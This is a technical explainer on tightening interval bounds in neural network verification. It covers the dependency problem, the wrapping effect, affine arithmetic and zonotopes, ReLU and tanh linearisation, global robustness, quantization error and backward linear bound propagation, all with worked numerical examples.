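# Affine Arithmetic, Taylor Models and Other Ways to Tighten Interval Bounds in Neural Network Verification

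## Why interval bounds overestimate

Neural network verification means proving that a trained network's output meets a stated requirement for every input in a given set, whereas testing covers only the inputs that somebody tried. The proof usually works through bounds. For example, if the output must stay below 20, a proven upper bound of 16 is enough. The bounds that take the least computation come from interval arithmetic, which replaces each number in a calculation with a range. Interval bounds are reliable, but for many networks they are far too wide to prove anything. Affine arithmetic, Taylor models and several related techniques give narrower bounds because they track how the quantities in a calculation depend on each other. Numerical analysts have long used some of these techniques to solve differential equations with guaranteed error bounds.

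### What a verifier proves

A verification problem consists of a network, a set of allowed inputs and a condition on the outputs. Ladner, Kaulen and colleagues (2026) call these three, together with a time limit, an instance in their report on the field's annual contest, *The 7th International Verification of Neural Networks Competition (VNN-COMP 2026)*. In a typical instance, the network classifies images, the input set contains every image that differs from a given one by at most a small ε in each pixel, and the condition is that the label stays the same. A verifier is a program that takes an instance and returns "holds", "violated" or "unknown".

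An answer of "violated" comes with an input that breaks the condition, which anyone can check by running the network on it. An answer of "holds" usually has no such quick check, so trusting it depends on the verifier being sound, meaning that its bounds never exclude a value that can occur. A sound verifier computes an enclosure, a set certain to contain every value the output can take. If the whole enclosure meets the condition, so does the network. The contest gives 10 points for a correct answer, 0 for "unknown", and −150 for a wrong answer.

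A sound verifier can still fail most of the time. Ideally it would also be complete, which *FAME* (2026), a paper on explaining network decisions with formal proofs, defines as being able to certify every true claim. Complete verifiers exist, but *The Fundamental Limits of Interval Arithmetic for Neural Networks* (Mirman, Baader and Vechev, 2021) points out that complete verification is NP-hard. In the worst case, the running time of every known complete method therefore grows very rapidly with the size of the network. For large networks, people mostly use methods that are sound but incomplete.

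With those methods, the usual failure is an answer of "unknown", which depends on the width of the enclosure and is no evidence about safety in either direction. Suppose an output really ranges over [0, 2] and the verifier has computed the enclosure [0, 4]. The verifier returns "unknown" both for the true claim that the output is at most 3 and for the false claim that it is at most 1. The input at which a loose bound peaks does not by itself count as a counterexample either, because it may be spurious, the term *Efficient Neural Network Verification via Order Leading Exploration of Branch-and-Bound Trees* (2025) uses for an input that satisfies the condition when run through the actual network.

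### The interval rules

Csendes (2024), in *Interval Based Verification of Adversarial Example Free Zones for Neural Networks*, sets out the rules for computing with ranges in this setting. For x in [a, b] and y in [c, d]:

- x + y lies in [a + c, b + d]
- x − y lies in [a − d, b − c]
- x · y lies between the smallest and the largest of ac, ad, bc and bd
- ReLU(x) lies in [max(0, a), max(0, b)]

ReLU is the most common activation function, the nonlinear step that follows each linear layer. It turns negative numbers into zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. Because it never decreases, its values at the two endpoints of an input interval are the bounds of the output interval.

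A linear layer computes z = Wx + b, with a fixed weight matrix W and a fixed vector b. The lower bound for each output uses the lower endpoint of every input with a positive weight and the upper endpoint of every input with a negative weight, and the upper bound does the reverse. If the input intervals have centres c and radii (half-widths) r, the output intervals have centres Wc + b and radii |W|r, where |W| contains the absolute values of the entries of W. Interval bound propagation applies these rules layer by layer, from input to output, and takes about as much computation as running the network twice.

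Each rule, applied on its own, gives the smallest sound interval if its operands vary independently. Inside a network they almost never do, because all the neurons are functions of the same inputs.

### The dependency problem

If x lies in [−1, 1], then x − x is 0, but the interval subtraction rule gives [−1 − 1, 1 − (−1)] = [−2, 2]. That is the correct range for the difference of two unrelated numbers in [−1, 1]. The rule uses only the endpoints of each operand, which don't show that both operands are the same variable. Overestimation caused by treating repeated or related quantities as if they varied independently is called the dependency problem.

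The bound therefore depends on how the formula is written. In *Learning Certified Neural Network Controllers Using Contraction and Interval Analysis*, Harapanahalli, Coogan and Davydov (2026) needed to prove that an expression in three uncertain quantities never becomes positive. Interval arithmetic on the textbook form gave [−5.75, 1.5], which doesn't prove this because the upper bound is positive. They then factored the expression, which leaves its value unchanged at every point, so that quantities were combined before a common multiplication. The same input ranges now gave [−5, 0], which proves the claim. Rewriting by hand works for a short formula but is infeasible for a network with thousands of neurons.

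A very small network already shows the problem, and it will serve as the running example. It has two inputs, x1 and x2, each in [−1, 1], two hidden neurons and one output:

h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2), h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2), y = h1 + h2

| Quantity | True range | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|
| x1 + x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| x1 − x2 | [−2, 2] | [−2, 2] |
| h1 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| h2 | [0, 2] | [0, 2] |
| y | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |

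Every bound is exact until the last line. The neuron h1 reaches 2 only when x1 = x2 = 1, where h2 is 0, and h2 reaches 2 only when x1 = 1 and x2 = −1, where h1 is 0. When both neurons are positive, y is (x1 + x2) + (x1 − x2) = 2·x1, which is at most 2. The interval sum adds the two maxima as though one input could produce both. Treating the first layer's outputs as two separate intervals discards the fact that x2 enters one neuron with a plus sign and the other with a minus sign. The ReLUs do not cause the overestimate, since without them y would equal 2·x1, with range [−2, 2], and intervals would still give [−4, 4].

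### The wrapping effect

The same loss can be seen geometrically. Intervals for several quantities form a box with sides parallel to the axes, but the set of values the quantities can take together is usually not a box. The wrapping effect is the overestimation that builds up when a calculation repeatedly encloses a tilted or curved set in such a box.

When the square with corners at (±1, ±1) is turned 45 degrees about its centre, its corners land on the axes at distance √2 from the centre. The smallest upright box around it is √2 times as wide as the original square, and half of that box is empty. An interval method carries only the box forward, so the next turn rotates the whole box, including the empty half, and the new enclosing box is wider by another factor of √2. After eight turns the square is back where it started, but the computed box is (√2)⁸ = 16 times as wide as the square. *Rigorously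 Computed Orbits of Dynamical Systems without the Wrapping Effect* also uses the 45-degree rotation as a simple case in which the excess grows exponentially with the number of steps.

In the running example, the first layer maps the input square to a larger, tilted square with corners at (2, 0), (0, 2), (−2, 0) and (0, −2). The box around it includes the point (2, 2), which no input reaches, because x1 would have to be 2. The ReLUs then map the tilted square to the triangle where h1 and h2 are nonnegative and add up to at most 2, while the interval box is the full square from (0, 0) to (2, 2). The false maximum of 4 occurs at (2, 2), and in this example the wrapping effect and the dependency problem both describe that same error.

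*Affine Iterations and Wrapping Effect* (Revol, 2022) works through a more extreme example from signal processing. A digital filter computes each new value as 1.8 times the last value, minus 0.9 times the one before it, plus a small multiple of an input signal that stays between 9.95 and 10.05. The true values settle near 14. But subtracting intervals adds their widths, so the widths follow the same recurrence with the minus changed to a plus, and after 100 steps the interval is about 10³³ wide.

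### Growth with depth

In *Make Interval Bound Propagation Great Again*, Krukowski, Wilczak and colleagues (2024) worked out how large the overestimate becomes in a simplified deep network. Its layers are random orthogonal maps of n-dimensional space (rotations and reflections), with no activation functions in between. These maps preserve lengths, so any growth in the bounds comes from the bounding method.

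If every input coordinate lies in [−1, 1], the rule for linear layers gives each output a radius equal to the sum of the absolute values in its row of the matrix. A row of a random orthogonal matrix is a random vector of length 1. Its n entries have an average absolute value of about √(2/(πn)), so the radius is about √(2n/π), with a spread that does not grow with n. Interval bound propagation then encloses the result in a box, and the next layer multiplies the radius by about the same factor. After k layers the radius is about (√(2n/π))^k.

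A composition of orthogonal maps is itself orthogonal, so the smallest box around the true output set has radius about √(2n/π) regardless of the number of layers. For n = 100, this radius is about 8, whereas interval arithmetic gives about 32,000 after five layers.

*Understanding Certified Training with Interval Bound Propagation* (Mao, Müller and colleagues, 2023) compares interval bounds with the best possible box for any purely linear network. The best possible box has radius |W_L ··· W_1|r, while interval bound propagation gives |W_L| ··· |W_1|r. The second radius can be larger because taking absolute values before multiplying the matrices prevents positive and negative paths from an input to an output from cancelling. The paper calls the first radius divided by the second "tightness", which is 1 when intervals are exact and close to 0 when they are too wide to be useful. For two layers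 of random Gaussian weights with 500 neurons between them, the expected tightness is about 0.056, which means the bounds are about 18 times too wide. Expected tightness falls exponentially as layers are added.

ReLUs slow the growth of interval widths but don't stop it. In *Fast Certified Robust Training with Short Warmup*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2021) calculated that a ReLU halves the expected width of an interval in a freshly initialized network. Under Xavier initialization, a common way of drawing the starting weights, each layer still multiplies the width by √n/4, where n is the number of inputs to each neuron. The largest layer in their experiments has n = 32,768, which gives a factor of 45.

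Ordinary robust training mostly doesn't fix this overestimation. Mao and colleagues measured tightness values of 0.001 and 0.007 in small image classifiers trained on deliberately perturbed images to resist adversarial attacks. These values mean that, for very small input boxes, the interval bounds widened between a hundred and a thousand times as fast as the true output range. Training directly on the interval bounds raised tightness to as high as 0.977 but greatly reduced accuracy. Krukowski and colleagues found that, even for moderate perturbations, their own classifiers' interval bounds on a class probability could be [0, 1], which is the full range of possible probabilities.

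Interval analysis also has a limit that training cannot remove. Mirman and colleagues proved that for any ReLU network that classifies just three points on a line, there is a valid robustness specification over those points that interval analysis cannot prove. Their more concrete result for networks with one hidden layer uses points two units apart with alternating labels. The goal is to prove that the network gives the right label everywhere within a distance α of each point, with α at most 1. With at least 2/α + 5 points (rounding 2/α up), interval analysis cannot prove this for any such network. For α = 0.5, nine points are enough. Some networks with one hidden layer do classify all these neighbourhoods correctly, so the limit comes from interval analysis rather than the task.

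### Keeping the variables

Overestimation occurs whenever a calculation replaces a formula with an interval and discards its variables. The remedies all store each quantity as a function of variables that it shares with other quantities, combine those functions, and convert the result to an interval as late as possible. For example, x − x is stored as 1·x − 1·x, so the coefficients cancel and the final interval is [0, 0]. For the filter, one of the fixes that Revol compares is to raise the recurrence matrix to the k-th power in ordinary arithmetic, where opposite signs still cancel, and to use intervals only at every k-th step. If k is large enough, the interval widths stop exploding.

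Wang, Pei and colleagues, in *Formal Security Analysis of Neural Networks using Symbolic Intervals*, applied the idea to networks in a tool called ReluVal. Their example is a toy network that computes a steering angle from a distance x in [4, 6] and an approach angle y in [1, 5]. The steering angle must stay below 20. One hidden neuron computes 2x + 3y, the other computes x + y, and the output is the first minus the second. Interval arithmetic gives [11, 27] − [5, 11] = [0, 22], and the proof fails because the upper bound is above 20. ReluVal subtracts the formulas first to get x + 2y, then inserts the ranges. This gives [6, 16], which is exact and proves the property.

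That example is easy because both hidden neurons are positive for every allowed input, so the ReLUs change nothing. When a neuron's input can take either sign, as it can for both neurons in the running example, no single linear formula describes the neuron's output. In that case, ReluVal uses plain numerical bounds for the neuron and no longer tracks how it depends on the inputs. Affine forms, which are weighted sums of shared variables, keep part of that dependence by adding a new variable for the error. Other methods store a pair of linear bounds or a polynomial instead.

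## Carrying affine forms through a network

Affine arithmetic means calculating with affine forms instead of intervals. Comba and Stolfi proposed it in *Affine Arithmetic and its Applications to Computer Graphics* (1993) for graphics programs, where interval bounds were often too wide to use. In one test, a program searched for the grid cells that a curve passes through. The program bounds the function whose zeros form the curve over each cell, and discards the cell if the bounds exclude zero. Otherwise it splits the cell, unless it is already the minimum size. The curve enters 66 of the smallest cells. The search took 847 evaluations and kept 180 empty cells with interval arithmetic, compared with 451 evaluations and 4 empty cells with affine arithmetic.

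Before affine arithmetic, Hansen's generalized interval arithmetic (1975) recorded, to first order, how each result depends on the inputs. Affine arithmetic added variables for the errors that arise during the calculation itself, as Kiel (2012) explains in *YalAA*, a paper about a software library. Those variables matter for neural networks because almost every activation function introduces an error.

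### From input ranges to output bounds

An affine form for a quantity x is

x = c + a1·e1 + a2·e2 + … + an·en

where c and the coefficients a1, …, an are known numbers. Each e is a noise symbol, a variable that ranges over [−1, 1] and stands for one source of uncertainty. An input that lies somewhere in [4, 6], for example, becomes 5 + e1. To turn a form back into an interval, add up the absolute values of its coefficients to get a radius r. The interval is [c − r, c + r].

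Bounding a network's output takes four steps:

1. Write each uncertain input as an affine form with its own noise symbol.
2. Carry the forms through each linear layer by scaling and adding coefficients, which involves no approximation.
3. At each nonlinear activation, replace the function with a straight line and add a new noise symbol to cover the line's largest error.
4. At the output, combine the forms into the quantity of interest, and only then convert to an interval.

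The method is sound because, at every stage, some assignment of values to the noise symbols makes all the forms equal to the true quantities at once. Stolfi and de Figueiredo (2003) call this property the fundamental invariant in *An Introduction to Affine Arithmetic*.

Krukowski and colleagues illustrate the second step with two linear expressions, A = 1 + x + 2y and B = 1 − x − 2y + z, where x, y and z each lie in [−1, 1]. Interval arithmetic gives [−2, 4] for A and [−3, 5] for B, so the sum gets [−5, 9]. Because x, y and z already behave as noise symbols, affine arithmetic adds the coefficients and gets 2 + z, whose exact range is [1, 3].

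The same cancellation makes affine forms exact for any purely linear network, apart from rounding. For the five random orthogonal layers of width 100 described earlier, they give a radius of about 8, while interval arithmetic gives about 32,000. They also prevent exponential growth of the bounds in digital filters. Rump and Kashiwagi's *Implementation and improvements of affine arithmetic* reports a 100-step filter run in which interval widths grew exponentially while affine widths stayed level.

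The fourth step is easy to get wrong. To prove that a classifier prefers label A to label B, one should subtract B's score form from A's and check that the lower bound of the difference is positive. Converting each score to an interval first would discard the noise symbols they share. *From Points to Sets* (2026), which checks safety conditions on a learned representation of a system's state, uses the general formula. The minimum of w·z + b is w·c + b − Σ|w·gj|, where z is the vector of forms, c is its vector of constants, and gj is its vector of coefficients for noise symbol ej.

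### Why affine forms describe a zonotope

Several affine forms with shared noise symbols describe a set of points, with one coordinate per form. Stolfi and de Figueiredo give the example

x = 20 − 4·e1 + 2·e3 + 3·e4

y = 10 − 2·e1 + e2 − e4

When all the symbols are 0, the point is at (20, 10). As e1 runs from −1 to 1, the point moves along a segment in the direction (−4, −2), and each of the other symbols moves it along another segment. The set of reachable points is therefore a sum of segments, or zonotope. In the plane, a zonotope is a polygon with a pair of parallel sides for each distinct direction, so this one has eight sides. Its area is 100, while the interval box [11, 29] × [6, 14] has area 144.

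A linear layer z = Wx + b maps segments to segments, so it maps a zonotope to another zonotope. If c is the centre and the columns of a matrix G hold the coefficients of the noise symbols, the new centre is Wc + b and the new matrix is WG. This keeps the signs in W, whereas the interval rule replaces W with |W| when computing the radius.

Every zonotope is symmetric about its centre, because reversing the sign of every noise symbol reflects a point through the centre. In the running example, the first layer's outputs are e1 + e2 and e1 − e2, which describe the tilted square exactly. The ReLUs map this square to a triangle, which has no centre of symmetry, so no zonotope matches it and the third step has to approximate it.

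### Multiplying two uncertain quantities

An ordinary layer multiplies its inputs only by fixed weights. Attention layers and models of physical systems also multiply uncertain quantities by each other, which needs a separate rule. Take x = x0 + Σ ai·ei and y = y0 + Σ bi·ei. Expanding the product gives

x·y = x0·y0 + Σ (x0·bi + y0·ai)·ei + (Σ ai·ei)(Σ bi·ei)

The first two parts make up an affine form. The last part is quadratic, so the rule replaces it with u·v·e_new, where u = Σ|ai| and v = Σ|bi| are the radii of the two factors.

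Comba and Stolfi multiply 10 + 2·e1 + e2 by 10 − 2·e1 + e3. The e1 terms cancel, and the product of the two radii, 3 × 3, becomes the coefficient of a new term e4. The result is 100 + 10·e2 + 10·e3 + 9·e4, with range [71, 129]. Interval arithmetic gives [49, 169], and the true range is [77, 121].

The error term is a product of two radii, so halving the width of every input divides it by four while the other terms only halve. For narrow inputs the bound therefore becomes nearly exact. Stolfi and de Figueiredo use x(10 − x) to show that intervals lack this property:

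| Range of x | True range of x(10 − x) | Affine bound | Interval bound |
|---|---|---|---|
| [3, 5] | [21, 25] | [21, 27] | [15, 35] |
| [3.9, 4.1] | [23.79, 24.19] | [23.79, 24.21] | [23.01, 25.01] |

The interval bound is five times too wide in both rows. The affine bound is 50% too wide in the first row and 5% too wide in the second.

Affine forms can also give looser bounds than intervals. Rump and Kashiwagi square the form 2 + e1, whose range is [1, 3]. The product rule gives 4 + 4·e1 + e2, with range [−1, 9], but interval arithmetic gives the exact [1, 9]. The affine range is too wide because the rule treats e2, which stands for e1², as a free variable in [−1, 1], although e1² is never negative and depends entirely on e1. Dividing by this square then fails in affine arithmetic because the range contains zero. To avoid this, Rump and Kashiwagi carry an ordinary interval alongside every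 affine form and intersect the two ranges after each operation.

Kiel describes variants that store errors differently. AF2 keeps separate terms for errors that can only be positive or only negative, which improves the bound on the square to [0, 9]. AF1 collects all approximation errors in a single term, and revised affine arithmetic collects them in an interval. Both keep the forms short, whereas the standard method adds symbols at every nonlinear step, which is a serious problem in wide networks.

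However, merging errors can loosen the bounds, because merged errors can no longer cancel. A hidden neuron usually feeds many neurons in the next layer, so its approximation error reaches the output along many paths, some positive and some negative. If the error has its own noise symbol, these contributions partly cancel at the output. This works only if the program computes each neuron's form once and reuses it. Comba and Stolfi warn that computing a shared expression twice creates two unrelated symbols for the same error.

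### The line that replaces a ReLU

Let z be the input to a ReLU, with range [l, u]. If l is at least 0, the output form is the same as the input form, and if u is at most 0, the output is 0. Both cases are exact. If l < 0 < u, the neuron is unstable, meaning that z can be positive or negative over the input set.

For an unstable neuron, choose a slope s between 0 and 1 and look at the difference ReLU(z) − s·z. For negative z the difference is −s·z, which falls from −s·l at the left end to 0 at z = 0. For positive z it is (1 − s)·z, which rises from 0 to (1 − s)·u at the right end. The difference therefore lies between 0 and m, where

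m = max(−s·l, (1 − s)·u)

and the output form is s·z + m/2 + (m/2)·e_new. The error radius is m/2. Raising s increases the first expression in the maximum and decreases the second, so m is smallest where the two are equal, at s = u/(u − l). The error radius is then −u·l/(2(u − l)).

For a neuron with range [−2, 2], like both hidden neurons in the running example, three slopes give these results:

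| Slope s | Error radius | Output form | Range of the neuron | Bound on y = h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 1 + e_new | [0, 2] | [0, 4] |
| 0.25 | 0.75 | 0.25·z + 0.75 + 0.75·e_new | [−0.5, 2] | [−0.5, 3.5] |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5·z + 0.5 + 0.5·e_new | [−1, 2] | [−1, 3] |

A slope of 0 discards the neuron's dependence on the inputs and reproduces interval arithmetic. A slope of 0.5 has the smallest error and keeps the most dependence, but it allows values down to −1, even though a ReLU output is never negative. Krukowski and colleagues chose a compromise by experiment, and their formula amounts to a slope of (u/(u − l))², which is 0.25 here.

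The last column shows how this plays out in the whole network. With slope 0.5, the hidden neurons are

h1 = 0.5·(e1 + e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e3

h2 = 0.5·(e1 − e2) + 0.5 + 0.5·e4

In the sum, e2 cancels and leaves y = 1 + e1 + 0.5·e3 + 0.5·e4, with range [−1, 3]. The true range is [0, 2]. Compared with the interval bound [0, 4], the upper end is tighter and the lower end is looser. All three bounds have width 4, so in this network the slope only moves the bound up or down. Since the interval and affine bounds are both sound, the output must lie in their intersection, [0, 3].

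On a smaller input set, the approximation may not be needed. If x1 lies in [0.4, 0.6] and x2 in [−0.1, 0.1], the inputs are 0.5 + 0.1·e1 and 0.1·e2, and both hidden neurons have range [0.3, 0.7]. Neither neuron is unstable, so the ReLUs add no error. The output is 1 + 0.2·e1, whose range [0.8, 1.2] is exact. Interval arithmetic gives the wider range [0.6, 1.4].

### The line that replaces tanh

The activation function tanh rises smoothly from −1 to 1 and is steepest at 0. Because it is curved everywhere except at 0, every tanh neuron with an uncertain input needs an error term. *From Points to Sets* takes the slope of the chord between the endpoints:

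s = (tanh u − tanh l)/(u − l)

The error tanh z − s·z has the same value at both endpoints. Inside the interval, it can peak or dip only where the derivative of tanh equals s, which means tanh z = ±√(1 − s). Evaluating the error at l and at whichever of those two points lie in [l, u] gives its range. The error radius is half the width of that range, and the constant to add to the line is the midpoint of the range.

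*Fast and Effective Robustness Certification* (Singh, Gehr and colleagues, 2018) uses a flatter line, whose slope s is the smaller of the derivatives of tanh at l and u. Tanh is at least this steep everywhere on the interval, so the error never decreases from left to right and its extremes are at the two ends. The error radius is (tanh u − tanh l − s(u − l))/2, and the output form has exactly the range [tanh l, tanh u].

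For tanh on [−1, 1], the chord has slope 0.762 and error radius 0.082, but its output form ranges over ±0.843. The flatter line, whose slope is the smallest derivative on the interval, 0.420, keeps the exact range of ±0.762, but its error radius is 0.342, about four times as large. ReLU has the same trade-off, with a chord slope of u/(u − l) and a smallest derivative of 0.

Rump and Kashiwagi found that neither range-preserving lines nor chords are always better. In one test they expanded (x − 3)⁸ into a polynomial with nine terms and evaluated it for x within 0.0001 of 4, where the true value stays within 0.001 of 1. Interval arithmetic gave [−658, 660], range-preserving lines gave [0.945, 1.063], and chords gave [0.978, 1.026].

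### AI2 and DeepZ

Gehr and colleagues brought zonotopes to neural network verification in 2018 with the analyser AI2. *Probabilistic Abstract Interpretation on Neural Networks via Grids Approximation* (2026) repeats a small example from that work. Two inputs, 1 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e2 and 2 + 0.5·e1 + 0.5·e3, share the symbol e1, and a neuron computes twice the first minus the second. The affine form bounds the output by [−2, 2], while interval arithmetic gives [−3, 3].

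AI2 handled ReLUs with a general-purpose operation for merging zonotopes, which was slow and lost precision. Singh and colleagues replaced it in their tool DeepZ with the minimum-error line above. They derived the slope u/(u − l) by minimizing the area of the parallelogram that encloses the ReLU's graph. That area is (u − l)·m, so minimizing it also minimizes the error. This rule treats each neuron separately, in time proportional to the number of noise symbols.

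On a small network for MNIST, a dataset of handwritten digits, DeepZ proved far more than AI2 in less time. It proved exactly as much as Fast-Lin, a tool based on linear bounds, and ran up to 2.5 times as fast. On a network with 88,500 hidden units, DeepZ proved robustness for 97% of test images when each pixel could change by up to 0.1, taking 133 seconds per image on average.

That network had been trained for robustness, but precision still fell quickly for larger perturbations. For a similarly trained network with 34,688 units, the proved share fell from 97% at a perturbation of 0.1 to 79% at 0.2 and 37% at 0.3, while the average time rose from 5 to 17 seconds. A larger input set makes more neurons unstable, and each unstable neuron adds an approximation error and a noise symbol.

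### How tight the bounds are in practice

Krukowski and colleagues measured more directly how close a bound is to the true output range, which the share of proved images does not show. They used convolutional networks of three sizes, trained on MNIST, CIFAR-10 (small colour photographs) and SVHN (photographed house numbers). They also used a network with four hidden layers of 100 neurons for Digits, a set of 8 × 8 images.

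Their main test used inputs where the classifier is least certain. They took one image from each class, drew line segments from one of them to the others, and picked a point on each segment close to where the predicted label changes. They put a small box around each point, bounded the output probabilities over the box, and recorded the widest interval. For comparison, they ran 1,000 random points from each box through the network and took the smallest box containing the outputs. The true range must contain this sampled box, and any sound enclosure must contain the true range, so if the sampled box and the enclosure nearly agree, both are close to the true range.

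They also tested doubletons, which come from guaranteed solvers for differential equations. A doubleton is a sum of two linearly transformed boxes. One part carries the linear dependence on the inputs, and the other collects errors in its own coordinate system, often one with perpendicular axes. Like affine forms, doubletons pass through linear layers exactly.

Affine forms and doubletons gave almost identical bounds, both far narrower than interval bounds. For the medium and large MNIST networks, the affine bounds came close to the sampled box. Doubletons were impractical at that size because their running time grows with the cube of the widest layer's width, and they took unacceptably long even for the small network on CIFAR-10 and SVHN. Setting half of the pixels in each image to zero did not change the ranking.

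Training on interval bounds reduced the advantage of affine forms. On Digits, the gap between interval and affine bounds shrank as the perturbation size used in training increased. Because such training lowers accuracy, affine forms are most useful for networks that were trained in the ordinary way and can't be retrained.

These experiments measured widths but did not count proved properties. They also left out the backward linear bounds that compete most directly with affine forms.

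### Comparing two runs of a network

Shared noise symbols can also link two runs of a network. Global robustness needs this link because it concerns every pair of nearby inputs, not just the neighbourhood of one chosen input. In *Differential Zonotopes for Verifying Global Robustness of DNNs*, Athavale, Teuber and colleagues (2026) require that if the network classifies an input with confidence above a threshold, every input within ε of it gets the same label.

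Bounding the two runs separately and subtracting the results does not work well. The paper's demonstration uses the same small network as the running example, with inputs in [0, 1] and the same input for both runs. The true difference between the outputs is 0. But the second hidden neuron is unstable, and each run creates its own noise symbol for the error. Those symbols do not cancel, and the difference comes out as [−1, 1]. (The paper's error coefficient is 0.5. The minimum-error line needs only 0.25, which would still leave [−0.5, 0.5].)

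Athavale and colleagues instead carry a third affine form through the network for the difference, Δ. The difference starts at 0 and stays 0 through the linear layer because the weights are the same. At a ReLU, the method uses the affine form for Δ to bound ReLU(x) − ReLU(x − Δ), which is 0 when Δ is 0.

For global robustness, the two inputs must be close but not equal. If an input has range [0, 1] and ε is 0.1, the method writes

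x = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e2

y = 0.5 + 0.45·e1 + 0.05·e3

The symbol e1 moves both inputs together, while e2 and e3 move them apart by at most 0.1. These forms cover exactly the pairs in [0, 1] that differ by no more than 0.1. When the bounds are too loose, the TwoSafe tool splits the range of a noise symbol and recomputes them.

With ε = 0.001 and a limit of two hours, the lowest confidence thresholds that TwoSafe could prove were:

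| Network | Inputs | ReLUs | Lowest threshold proved | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Law (bar exam results) | 4 | 7 | 0.6 | 1.3 s |
| LHC (particle classification) | 16 | 80 | 0.9 | 0.7 s |
| ACAS Xu (aircraft collision avoidance) | 5 | 300 | 0.7 | 6,742 s |
| HAR (activity from wearable sensors) | 561 | 500 | 0.6 | 1.4 s |

The lowest threshold tested was 0.6. The previous tool for this property had handled at most 15 ReLUs, and on the three larger networks it timed out, ran out of memory or reported spurious counterexamples.

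The difficulty of verification depends on more than network size. HAR is the largest network but one of the fastest to verify, perhaps because its training penalized large weights. ACAS Xu has six hidden layers, so approximation errors pass through more ReLUs. Even HAR became hard to verify when ε rose to 0.01, and TwoSafe could then prove only the 0.99 threshold.

### Bounding quantization error

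Quantization stores a network's weights and intermediate values as integers with few bits, which saves memory and computation but changes the outputs. In *Zonotopic Analysis of Quantization Error in Neural Networks*, Debbas, Goubault and Putot (2026) bound the largest possible difference between the outputs of a network and those of its quantized copy.

In the quantized copy, each hidden neuron rounds its value to the nearest integer and then clamps it between 0 and a maximum C. Debbas and colleagues enclose the combined staircase-shaped function between two parallel lines, which adds one noise symbol instead of the two that separate treatment of rounding and clamping would add. If the range of the neuron's input stays within the clamping limits and crosses at least one rounding threshold, the lines have slope 1 and the error is ±0.5. If the range extends past a limit, the slope and the error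 depend on its endpoints.

They also tried constrained zonotopes, which add linear inequalities on the noise symbols. For each unstable ReLU with input z and output h, the inequalities are h ≥ 0 and h ≥ z. These inequalities exclude the impossible negative outputs that the slope of u/(u − l) allows. In the running example, they give [0, 3], the same as intersecting the affine and interval bounds. Computing a bound now requires solving a linear program, an optimization problem with linear constraints, instead of adding up coefficients.

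The experiments covered ten ACAS Xu networks, three levels of precision (6, 8 and 10 bits) and five input radii. The comparison method was the symbolic mode of an existing tool, QEBVerif. Average widths of the error bounds, with average times in brackets, were:

| Input radius | Zonotopes | Constrained zonotopes | QEBVerif, symbolic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.012 | 2.3 (1 ms) | 1.4 (94 ms) | 8.5 (422 ms) |
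| 0.023 | 7.7 (1 ms) | 4.7 (170 ms) | 14.9 (485 ms) |
| 0.051 | 175.0 (3 ms) | 111.9 (413 ms) | 74.0 (611 ms) |
| 0.074 | 512.2 (1 ms) | 326.5 (541 ms) | 194.4 (641 ms) |
| 0.102 | 1,108.4 (3 ms) | 705.6 (691 ms) | 435.0 (660 ms) |

At the two smallest radii, even plain zonotopes gave narrower bounds than QEBVerif, in a few thousandths of a second or less. QEBVerif gave the tightest bounds from 0.051 upwards. These are averages, and the results varied with the number of bits. At a radius of 0.023, constrained zonotopes were much tighter than QEBVerif for 6 bits (5.1 against 34.3) but slightly looser for 10 bits (3.7 against 2.8).

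The large widths at the bottom of the table probably have little to do with quantization. Using more bits should reduce the quantization error, but at a radius of 0.074 the zonotope bounds changed by less than 0.3% between 6 and 10 bits. Debbas and colleagues propagate bounds through the two networks separately and subtract at the end, so the approximation errors of the two runs add up instead of cancelling. The same happens in the naive subtraction that Athavale and colleagues avoid. Sharing only the input symbols between the networks made almost no difference to the average width, which was 361.18 with sharing and 361.11 without.

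## Bounding each output backwards with linear functions

An affine form has only one slope for each unstable ReLU, and any slope above 0 allows impossible negative outputs. The main alternative bounds each neuron's output from below and above with two linear functions of its input, whose slopes can differ. A verifier then substitutes these functions into each other, working back from the network's output to its inputs. *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* (LeCates and Wu, 2026) reports that an optimized version of this method, alpha-CROWN, underlies the two top-ranked verifiers in the 2024 and 2025 contests.

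### The substitution, step by step

Let z be the input to an unstable ReLU, with range [l, u]. The upper function is the line through the ReLU's two endpoints, u/(u − l)·(z − l). The lower function is α·z, where α can be any number from 0 to 1. For a stable neuron, both functions equal the exact output, either z or 0.

Li, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Bridging Control with Neural Network Verifier alpha-beta-CROWN*, describe how to combine these functions. To find a lower bound on an output:

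1. Write the output as a weighted sum of the last hidden layer's neurons, plus a constant.
2. Replace each neuron with its lower function if its coefficient is positive, and with its upper function if its coefficient is negative.
3. Replace each ReLU input z with the weighted sum from the layer before. Collect the coefficients of each earlier neuron.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until only the network's inputs remain.
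5. Find the smallest value of the resulting linear function over the input set. For a box, the interval rule for linear layers gives this value.

For an upper bound, the method swaps the lower and upper functions in step 2 and finds the largest value in step 5. The sign rule keeps the method sound because multiplying an inequality by a negative number reverses it. Step 3 is exact, so terms of opposite sign in the same earlier neuron cancel.

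The input set can also have shapes other than a box. For example, if it consists of all points within Euclidean distance ε of x0, the smallest value of a·x + b is a·x0 + b − ε‖a‖, where ‖a‖ is the Euclidean length of the coefficient vector a.

In the running example, both ReLU inputs, z1 = x1 + x2 and z2 = x1 − x2, have range [−2, 2]. Each neuron's upper function is therefore 0.5·z + 1, and

y = h1 + h2 ≤ 0.5·z1 + 1 + 0.5·z2 + 1 = x1 + 2 ≤ 3.

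Choosing α = 0 for both neurons gives the lower bound y ≥ 0. The resulting interval is [0, 3], compared with a true range of [0, 2].

The minimum-error affine form gives [−1, 3]. Its upper line is the same, but an affine form must use one slope for both lines, so its lower line also has slope 0.5, which gives y ≥ 0.5·z1 + 0.5·z2 = x1 ≥ −1. Here the best slope for the upper bound is a poor one for the lower bound. Intersecting the affine and interval bounds also gives [0, 3], but it only takes the better endpoints from two complete calculations. Separate lower and upper functions allow a different lower slope for every neuron, and a new set of slopes for every quantity to be bounded.

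### Bounds for the hidden neurons

The two lines for a ReLU depend on l and u, the bounds on its input, so a verifier must bound every hidden neuron before it can bound the output. Li and colleagues do this layer by layer, running the same procedure with each hidden neuron as the output. Interval arithmetic is exact for the first layer's ReLU inputs when the network's inputs vary independently, but each later layer needs its own backward passes.

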